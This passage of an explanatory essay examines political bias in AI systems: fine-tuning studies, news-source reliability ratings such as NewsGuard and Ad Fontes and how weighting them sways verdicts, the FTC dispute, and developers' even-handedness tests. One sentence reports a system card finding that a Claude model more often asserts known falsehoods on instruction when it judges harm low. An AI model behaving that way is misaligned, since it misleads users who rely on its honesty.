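Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, give another reason to doubt that accurate training data pushes models in one direction. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that were factually defensible but leaned right. The model moved right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left. Because the answers were arguments rather than bare facts, the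 study doesn't directly test training on truth. But it shows that a dataset with nothing clearly false in it can still push a model left or right, depending on what it includes.

### The missing control

Training a model can change its political answers even when the training data isn't about politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer sports teams from coastal states and another to prefer Southern teams. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but both moved in similar ways, showing more support for both gun rights and abortion. Alongside their main result, Graham and colleagues found that the model trained on right-leaning economics scored higher than before on tests for both extreme right-wing and extreme left-wing views.

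The MIT experiment therefore needed a comparison with models trained on something other than truth. The most informative one would reverse the labels, so that the same Pythia models learned to prefer the false statements. If truth causes the left lean, the reversed models should lean right. If they also lean left, something else about the training or the test causes it. Fulay and colleagues report no such comparison.

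*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) uses a careful control to test whether training makes models doubt claims from people in lower-status jobs. AlDahoul and Zaki counted an effect only if it was larger than the change the same training caused in the models' reactions to irrelevant details, such as the person's star sign or pet. Only models trained with one particular recipe showed an effect this large, which is also a reason not to generalise from Pythia to every model.

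### Whether current systems show the effect

No one appears to have published a replication of the truth-training experiment on a large recent model. Later studies mostly measure the politics of finished models, whose training mixes truthfulness with many other goals. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, moved three model families to the left. This shift is consistent with an effect of truth training, but the study can't separate that effect from the effects of training for politeness or harmlessness.

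The evidence on model size is mixed too. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting-advice questionnaire and found the strongest left lean in larger models. *Only a Little to the Left* found that size made little difference among open instruction-tuned models.

Even the finding that ordinary reward models lean left depends on the test. Elle examined seven of these models, apparently including two of the three in the MIT study, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The models' scores best matched the opinions of people from the South with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with a simple left lean. But matching a group's survey answers is different from choosing between two opposed statements, so both findings could be correct.

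The 2024 result is therefore good evidence that reward models trained on apolitical facts can have political preferences, but weak evidence that truth itself causes them. It is also little guide to the size of any such effect in current chatbots.

### How the three views interpret the result

People who think ratings of settled facts are neutral can accept this result without changing their minds. Nobody took a political side by marking "orangutans are great apes" as true. The problem began when a model trained on such facts scored statements about family leave, which a truthfulness rating should leave open. They would use the reward model only on settled questions, which is sensible but difficult in practice because a reward model scores any text it receives.

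The lean may come from pretraining or from the test pairs, and neither involves a value judgement about the facts, so the experiment doesn't prove that even apolitical facts have a political slant. The economics experiment by Graham and colleagues is better evidence that every rating contains value judgements, because the choice between two defensible sets of answers decided which way the model moved.

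People who define neutrality as agreement across political groups care less about where the lean comes from than about whether both sides accept the model's scores. A developer could add pairs of opposing statements on contested issues to the training data and penalise the model for scoring one side higher. This would probably reduce the lean, but if the pairs included factual claims, it would also teach the model to ignore real differences in the evidence.

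## Whether source reliability ratings favour one side

A political preference can enter a model's answers through the sources it uses as well as through its training. A chatbot that searches the web needs a way to handle disagreements between publishers. One method is source weighting, which gives more weight to sources with higher reliability scores. Any slant in the scores carries over to every answer that depends on them.

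Suppose five outlets report on a claim. Two outlets with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 support it, and three with weights of 0.4 each contradict it. The supporters' share of the total weight is

(0.9 + 0.8) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 1.7 ÷ 2.9 = 59%.

If every outlet counts equally, support is two out of five, or 40%. A system that calls a claim true when support exceeds 50% will reach opposite verdicts from the same five reports, depending on whether it weights the outlets by reliability. Raising the three low weights from 0.4 to 0.6 would also reverse the weighted verdict. If those three outlets share a political leaning, whoever scored them has decided the verdict without examining the claim.

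The 59% is not the probability that the claim is true. If the weights were the outlets' real chances of being right about a yes-or-no claim, their errors were independent, and the claim was initially as likely to be true as false, the probability would be over 99%. This is because a report from an outlet that is wrong 60% of the time is evidence for the opposite of what it says. But the higher figure isn't credible either, because outlets copy one another and their scores mostly measure something other than how often they are right.

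### NewsGuard's nine criteria

One of the best-known sets of scores comes from NewsGuard, a New York company that the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria worth a total of 100 points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoids publishing significant falsehoods | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
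| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none, and calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. A trained journalist drafts each rating and asks the site for comment if it seems likely to fail a criterion. A senior editor and both chief executives then review the draft.

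NewsGuard awards many of its points for good practice, so a score can be a poor guide to accuracy. A site that regularly published falsehoods could fail the first two criteria, pass the other seven and score 60, which NewsGuard describes as credible with exceptions. A site that published nothing false could score 55, and count as unreliable, if it issued no corrections, mixed news with opinion, and failed to disclose its owners, label its advertising or name its editors. Readers may have good reasons to care about these practices, but a system that used the scores as weights would give the first site more weight than the second.

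NewsGuard calls the criteria apolitical and points out that there is no liberal or conservative way to post corrections. The same is true of most of the transparency criteria, but less true of the rule on news and opinion, which penalises a site for advancing a point of view without disclosing it. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, scores 80. It loses 7.5 points for naming its owner only on its terms-of-service page and 12.5 because NewsGuard decided that it has an undisclosed conservative perspective. To apply this rule, an analyst has to notice that an outlet has a perspective, and people notice a slant more easily when they don't share it. The rule could therefore penalise one side more than the other even if every analyst applied it in good faith.

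### Ad Fontes's mixed panels

Ad Fontes Media, which publishes the Media Bias Chart, tries to control directly for its raters' politics. Its method, described by Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, starts with individual articles. One left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst each score an article for reliability, from 0 to 64, and for bias, from −42 (left) to +42 (right). They usually work together on a video call, but each chooses scores before seeing the others'.

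If all three scores fall within eight points of one another on both scales, Ad Fontes averages them. Otherwise the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If the scores are still more than eight points apart, a second panel takes over. Analysts report their own political leanings and classify one another's as a check.

This is a stricter test than a plain average across parties, but it tolerates a small, consistent disagreement. If right-leaning analysts always scored left-wing outlets eight points lower than their left-leaning colleagues did, no article would need a discussion. A lone dissenter may also give way during discussion for the wrong reasons. Ad Fontes could address both problems by publishing the scores from before discussion separately for left- and right-leaning analysts.

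When Ad Fontes combines article scores into an outlet's score, it gives extra weight to articles that score below 24 for reliability, because it considers an outlet with even 5% inaccurate or fabricated content highly unreliable. Suppose an outlet has nine articles scoring 40 and one scoring 10. The plain average is 37, but if the low-scoring article counts five times, the outlet's score falls to about 29. The real formula is secret, so outsiders can't check how much the weighting changes the ranking or which side it affects more. The choice of articles also affects the score, because Ad Fontes picks the most prominent ones, and many publishers give their most opinionated work the most prominent positions.

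Ad Fontes also uses a machine-learning model, trained on the analysts' scores, to rate about 150,000 articles a day. The model's scores differ from the analysts' by about four points on average. Otero and colleagues consider this quite accurate because the analysts' own scores have a standard deviation of about three. However, the average error doesn't measure whether the errors favour one side. If the model scored every left-leaning article four points too high and every right-leaning article four points too low, its average error would still be four points, but the gap between the two sides would be off by eight.

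### How far rating systems agree

If one company's scores reflected its own politics, they should differ from those of companies with other staff and methods. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites. (The first author is not the Lin who created TruthfulQA.) The sets included ratings from NewsGuard, Ad Fontes, Media Bias/Fact Check and the professional fact-checkers who rated Pennycook and Rand's 60 news sites.

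Correlations between pairs of sets of ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Lin and colleagues estimated missing ratings statistically and combined the sets into a single score, which captured 68% of the variation in the data. They concluded that experts broadly agree on which outlets are better, and that the differences may therefore be real.

Sets of ratings can agree on how outlets rank and still produce different results when their scores are used as weights. Suppose The New York Times supports a claim that Fox News and Breitbart, two conservative outlets, both contradict. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the weighting formula to the published scores, which Lin and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 1. The NewsGuard scores date from 2022.

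| Rating set | New York Times | Fox News | Breitbart | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad Fontes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 42% |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 43% |
| NewsGuard | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 48% |
| Combined score | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Professional fact-checkers | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Lasser and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 64% |

Every set of ratings ranks the three outlets in the same order, but the claim would be rated true under half of the sets and false under the other half. The verdicts differ because the gaps between the outlets' ratings differ, and correlation is largely insensitive to the size of those gaps.

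Cut-offs have the same problem. The fact-checkers scored 80% of their sites below 0.60, while Ad Fontes scored only 29% of its sites that low. Much of this gap is because Pennycook and Rand deliberately included many fake-news and hyper-partisan sites. But ratings of the same outlet can also differ widely. The fact-checkers gave the progressive site Common Dreams 0.03, and Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75.

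Those low marks for a progressive site count against the idea that fact-checkers simply reward their own side. The conservative Daily Caller (0.47) also scored slightly higher than the liberal Daily Kos (0.41) in the combined ratings. But agreement between sets of ratings doesn't rule out a shared lean, just as agreement among fact-checkers doesn't. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings removes biases found in only one set but keeps any that all the sets share.

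### The charge that the scores lean left

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that monitors the press, has compared NewsGuard's scores for left- and right-leaning outlets, using AllSides' classifications. Left-leaning outlets averaged 91 points and right-leaning ones 66, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*. NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today’s Perfect Score Unchanged* reports a similar MRC result, with averages of 93 and 66. The group also complained about Ad Fontes, which by its count rated 64% of left-leaning outlets reliable but only 32% of right-leaning ones, according to The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit*.

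NewsGuard responds in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC (now MS NOW), the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos. It adds that, within months of each other, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias towards them. Ad Fontes makes the same point in *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*.

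This evidence doesn't settle whether the ratings favour one side. A difference in average scores, like a difference in the number of flagged posts, could reflect either bias among the raters or real differences in the outlets' reliability. NewsGuard's pairs show that a conservative outlet can score well, but a rater who took ten points off every conservative site could still produce similar pairs. Complaints from both sides show only that both have outlets with low scores.

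Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, studied the database more systematically, with over 11,000 sources in nine countries. The Complexity Science Hub, where several of them work, summarises their results in *NewsGuard* (2025). The team checked the US, British and German lists by hand and found that NewsGuard had missed almost no sites with substantial traffic. The sites it had missed did not lean consistently in either direction. This is fairly convincing evidence that NewsGuard doesn't choose its sites to make one side look bad.

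The team also thinks a bias in the scores is unlikely, but its case is weaker. Left-leaning sources scored higher on average in the US, and nearly twice as high as right-leaning ones in Germany and Austria. Lühring attributes the US gap to many small partisan sites on the right that lack the editorial practices and transparency NewsGuard looks for. That may well be true, but the explanation relies on NewsGuard's own criteria, and critics dispute both the criteria and how NewsGuard applies them.

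A breakdown of the 25-point gap by criterion would be more useful than another average. If most of the gap came from undisclosed owners and missing bylines, anyone could check it by visiting the sites. If most of it came from the criteria on falsehoods and on opinion, it would depend on the analysts' judgement, which researchers could test with blind ratings like those in the AllSides survey.

The gap in scores can decide a weighted verdict. When one average outlet from each side disagrees and no other outlet has reported on the claim, the left-leaning outlet has 91 ÷ (91 + 66), or 58%, of the weight. It therefore wins every such dispute, even when the right-leaning outlet is correct. This would happen even if the scores fairly summarised both outlets' overall records.

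### China Daily and Newsmax

The most awkward comparison for NewsGuard is between China Daily, which the Chinese government owns, and the conservative American outlet Newsmax. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* (2026) reports that China Daily scores 44.5 and Newsmax scores 20. Nearly all of the difference comes from a 22-point pass-or-fail criterion on falsehoods, which China Daily passes and Newsmax fails.

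Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that China Daily's false claims were not frequent enough for it to fail. He said NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and conceded that Chinese censorship may keep such evidence from coming out. He thought this was better than guessing. The rule is reasonable and applies to every publisher, but it favours those in countries where reporters can't investigate. A score of 44.5 in China therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a score of 44.5 in the US, and a system that weighted sources by these scores would wrongly treat the two as equivalent.

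One of the claims against Newsmax concerned its interview with a safety consultant, who concluded from video that Renée Good was driving directly at a federal immigration agent before she was killed in Minneapolis. Analyses by The Washington Post and The New York Times contradicted this. If NewsGuard relied on those analyses, it used the work of two leading newspapers to lower the score of one of their critics. The newspapers may have been right, but a rating system can preserve its own mistakes if high-scoring outlets help decide which outlets score low.

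The Washington Free Beacon, which NewsGuard marks down, has an interest in the argument. It found that 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 gave to Republicans. Those donations don't show how the staff score outlets. More relevantly, the Free Beacon disputed an example of false reporting listed in its NewsGuard entry and produced web pages that supported its original story. NewsGuard removed the example without admitting a mistake and said the example had not affected the score.

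### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard's scores affect publishers' income because advertisers use them to decide where not to place ads. In a November 2024 letter to technology companies, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard (2024) replied that it blocks nothing and only gives readers information. The same month, Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, wrote that NewsGuard had led advertiser boycotts that might be illegal. President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

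The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records of its methods, journalism and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, but the FTC wanted more. In September the agency approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that in effect stopped the new company from using NewsGuard. The condition covers ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

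NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for its opinions. NewsGuard had also asked the FTC to cancel its demand for records. The FTC refused in March, saying NewsGuard had not shown that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking or that the company's speech was the reason for the demand.

In April three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar conditions in a settlement. They may still use such ratings when an advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for records. It said the settlement showed that its concern was collusion, not NewsGuard's views, according to The Washington Times (2026). Crovitz answered that NewsGuard had no contracts with the three groups, so the FTC could hardly have been worried about competition.

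Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. In June, NewsGuard asked the appeals court to reverse the decision (MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). By early October, the appeals judges had held a hearing and questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation and the merger condition had caused (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

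A victory for either side would be weak evidence about whether the scores are fair. NewsGuard argues that the government may not punish it for its ratings even if they are biased, and the FTC's stated case is about collusion between advertising companies. An earlier judgment didn't settle the question either. In 2025 a federal court dismissed a defamation suit against NewsGuard by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, because the ratings were protected editorial opinion. A rating that is legally an opinion can still be even-handed, but that status makes it harder to present the scores as neutral measurements, ready for a machine to use.

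### What chatbots cite

A chatbot can favour some sources without anyone giving it a list of scores. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Some of the models could search the web, and the team recorded which sites they cited. The team measured each site's reliability by its NewsGuard score and its political leaning by who had shared its links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans).

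The team reports that the cited sources had "a strong liberal bias", but this describes the sites' audiences rather than their accuracy. A careful fact-checking site would count as left-leaning if most of the people who shared its links were Democrats. The measure also does not show why the models cited these sites. The search engine may have ranked them highly, the models may have preferred them, or right-leaning sites may have published less about the claims.

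Some publishers also block AI companies from using their work. The fact-checking site Snopes blocks most chatbots from copying its content. A chatbot's sources therefore depend partly on which publishers allow access, and the share that do may differ between left-leaning and right-leaning publishers.

A tester could check whether the lean affects the verdicts by running the same claims twice, once with the normal search and once with the search limited to right-leaning outlets that have good reliability scores. If few verdicts changed, the lean would matter much less than it seems, while many changes would mean that the choice of sources was deciding the answers.

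Another part of the study shows how strong that influence can be. DeVerna and colleagues asked the models to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or to say that they lacked information. They scored the answers by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each rating equal weight and reaches 1 when every answer is right. Without help, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did little better, and web search helped moderately. When they supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o's score rose to as much as 0.90.

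DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models need carefully selected sources. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the answer key, so the test mostly shows that a model can find the relevant article among thousands and repeat its conclusion. That would be useful in a product, but it would work just as well with a database from an organisation that had reached the opposite conclusions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better without help, but better reasoning would not remove the need to choose whose conclusions go into the database.

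### Products with the weights built in

NewsGuard now sells a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, whose sources it has chosen in advance. At the launch in June, the company promised that the chatbot would answer only from 12,000 sources that NewsGuard rates as reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated (NewsGuard, 2026). These include newspapers, opinion sites from across the political spectrum, think tanks, hospitals and universities. The company says it has trained the chatbot to cite a source for every fact and to report all sides of a story.

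Restricting the sources in this way amounts to giving some outlets a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. In the five-outlet example, the two outlets with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would remain and the three with 0.4 would be excluded. Support for the claim would rise from 59% to 100%, and a user would not learn that any outlet had disagreed. This does little harm if the excluded outlets are hoax sites or Russian propaganda, but more if one of them is the only outlet to have reported an inconvenient fact.

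The cut-off also makes small differences in score important. A site at 62 that lost the 7.5 points awarded for disclosing its ownership would fall to 54.5, which NewsGuard classes as unreliable. If the chatbot's limit is 60, it would then exclude everything the site publishes from its answers, although the site's accuracy had not changed. The site would also lose income, because NewsGuard shares revenue with the publishers that the chatbot cites.

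NewsGuard's main argument for the product is that ordinary chatbots are worse. It says the leading models repeat false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time, partly because propaganda networks have filled the web with material meant for the models to find. The figure comes from audits by NewsGuard, which has a financial interest in the result because it sells the product. The audits use prompts about false claims already in circulation, so they don't measure the error rate on everyday questions.

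Since May, NewsGuard's browser extension has shown subscribers the company's score next to each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites (NewsGuard, 2026). The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, appears with a score of 15 out of 100. The extension doesn't change the chatbot's answer, and users decide how much weight to give the score, so people who distrust NewsGuard can ignore it.

Critics have worried more about hidden uses. In 2023 NewsGuard began offering its scores to AI companies as training data, which the Free Beacon's article presents as a way of building the company's judgements into chatbots. There is little sign that this has happened with American outlets. Skibinski says AI companies do not license the ratings of domestic news sites and use only a separate product about Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Anthropic and Microsoft said they do not train their models on NewsGuard's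 data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not answer.

### Borrowing an encyclopedia's judgement

A developer who doesn't want to score publishers can rely on Wikipedia, as Google did when it required Wikipedia support for every memory question in its FACTS benchmark. But Wikipedia's editors also have to decide which publishers an article may cite. In 2017 they ruled out citing the Daily Mail, a right-leaning British newspaper, in most circumstances. The politically balanced panel of Americans in the study of Twitter suspensions rated the same newspaper relatively trustworthy.

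The two groups were answering somewhat different questions, because a newspaper can seem trustworthy to readers and still be too careless for an encyclopedia. Even so, the example shows that a consensus among editors can produce a different list from a consensus among the public, and a benchmark that takes its answers from Wikipedia relies on the editors' list.

Elon Musk has long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and in October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model. Switching from one encyclopedia to the other would only replace one set of decisions about sources with another, so it would not make a rating neutral. It would be more useful for a benchmark's makers to look up every answer in both and review by hand the items on which they differ. Where one had copied the other, their agreement would be weak evidence that an answer is true.

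### Why equal weights are not neutral either

Ignoring who published a claim also has political effects, because it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most. Suppose a propaganda network repeats a false story on 50 websites and ten independent newsrooms deny it. With equal weights, support for the story is 50 out of 60, or 83%. If each of the 50 sites has a weight of 0.05 and each newsroom has a weight of 0.8, support falls to 24%.

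A system can also correct for this without rating any outlet's reliability, if it recognises that the 50 sites carry one story and counts that story once. Support then falls to one out of 11, or 9%. The same rule applies to respectable news. Many outlets reprint reports from agencies such as the Associated Press, and ten copies of one report should count as one confirmation.

Counting original reports is harder when several outlets did their own reporting and still disagree. In that case, who is speaking matters, as Loi argues about testimony, and a source's track record is evidence. A reporter who has been right about a ministry's plans 19 times out of 20 is more credible than one who has been right half the time.

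That argument supports using records more than using general scores. The reporter's record concerns similar claims, whereas a NewsGuard score covers every subject an outlet reports on and combines whether it publishes falsehoods with whether it names its writers and labels advertising. An outlet may be excellent on business and careless about immigration. Separate scores for each subject, based on claims that later events confirmed or refuted, would be better weights. However, they would take far more work, and later events would never settle many political claims.

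A system should use primary documents to rate the claims it can check, such as a vote count or the text of a law. For other claims, it can calculate support several times, once with equal weights and then with different sets of reliability scores. If a claim passes every time or fails every time, its rating doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the outlets. The claim in the first example has 59% support under one weighting and 40% under the other, so it would be honest to describe it as disputed and name the outlets on each side.

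## What developers claim and what the US government requires

Most AI developers also say their chatbots answer political questions by naming the disagreement and describing both sides. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test to support that claim. Both had commercial reasons. In July President Trump had signed an order to keep what he called "woke AI" out of the federal government, and complaints about bias had become a business risk for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025).

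### Anthropic's paired prompts

The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses mirrored requests. A model gets two prompts on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. There are 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. A Claude model then grades the responses on three properties:

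- **Even-handedness:** whether both responses are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the first four roughly equal. The comparison wasn't quite fair because Claude ran with its usual system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation), which includes an instruction to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, though Gemini still scored highest.

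When Anthropic checked its grader, Claude, against others, GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs of responses it graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on the decision to count a polite evasion as unequal treatment.

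Anthropic still uses the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user of a position, neither of which has much to do with facts. A model can also become more even-handed while becoming less honest. The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low.

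### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Its test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. One of OpenAI's models grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). The grader scores an answer as more biased if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's anger, presents a political opinion as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without a good reason.

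The worst scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores are hard to interpret because they don't measure the percentage of answers that were biased, and even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. In the test, angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

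OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test leaves out web search, so it doesn't cover bias in the choice of sources.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests lack transparency and that nobody knows whether developers can game them. This criticism is fair to OpenAI, which gives only examples of its questions, but less fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. Outside researchers have since used them to test newer models.

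### What counts as settled

Both tests mostly measure balance. Neither checks an answer's claims against an answer key, so they aren't truthfulness ratings. In Anthropic's test, a model earns marks for giving both sides evidence of similar strength. That is reasonable for questions like abortion or the right size of government. But if the evidence on a topic is lopsided, a model that reports it accurately could lose marks.

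Anthropic's written aims for Claude avoid this problem by including factual accuracy and by asking for several perspectives only where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI similarly penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". In both cases, somebody has to decide which questions are settled before judging whether an answer is neutral. Raters face the same decision, and neither company says whose agreement it would count.

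It matters whose agreement counts. Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but the American public is divided. Claude should state the fact if consensus means agreement among experts, but if it means agreement among citizens, Claude should present two sides, which would be false balance. Moral questions are harder still, because there is no recognised group of experts whose agreement would settle them. Most Americans have long supported the death penalty, while many other democracies have abolished it and regard the matter as closed.

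Anthropic has also trained Claude to answer in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. This rule works well for opinions, but it could discourage a model from stating facts that people associate with one party.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google told the Washington Post that Gemini gives "balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology". This is the developer claim that best fits the outside evidence, although when Gemini's responses in NewsBench were not neutral, they leaned left more often than right.

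When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous version. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, more than any other model tested. Both figures could be right, because a model may answer a question about gun control and still decline to write a partisan essay on it. A lower refusal rate is also weak evidence that the model helps both political sides equally.

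xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes a different claim. Musk promotes Grok as "truth-seeking" and opposed to "woke" AI, which is a promise to be right rather than balanced. But Brookings describes how Musk has intervened when he disliked an answer. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day a new version blamed low birth rates. Neither answer is a fact that anyone could check, so the edit replaced one opinion with another.

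### How slanted chatbots seem to Americans

Outside researchers have mostly asked models about policy choices instead of facts, which avoids the question of which facts are settled. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall of Stanford asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty. More than 10,000 Americans then rated the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

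People perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's. xAI's models came second, despite Musk's promises. Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is good evidence that both sides could see the slant, but not that the answers were wrong. Hall, who also advises Forum AI, accepts that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral and that one that seems neutral may be incorrect. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would be training it to sound fair, which wouldn't ensure that its answers were correct.

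### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen questions from that study to newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The results were fairly stable when the Post then asked every question five times and had an AI model sort those answers.

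OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. It supported abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies this model as GPT-5.5 and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers were left-leaning.

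These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of no bias in any direction. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. A 30-word limit makes it harder to present two sides, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini presented both under the same limit. A fairer reading is that when GPT-5.5 has room for only one side, it nearly always presents the left's. Longer answers may hide or correct this preference.

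Gemini's approach also has a drawback. It was the only model to give arguments both for and against when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post's method counts that as a balanced answer. Under Anthropic's rule, it would be a mistake if there is a moral consensus against wars of conquest, and most people would probably say there is.

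### Opposite subjects, same request

A chatbot can present both sides and still treat them differently in its choice of words. Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to measure this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). They chose 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles for the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of Christianity's harms but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered narrower criticisms instead.

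GPT-5.5 was also the judge. For "sentiment consistency", it compared the two responses against a list of 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only. For "helpfulness consistency", it scored how fully each response did what the user asked. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
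| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
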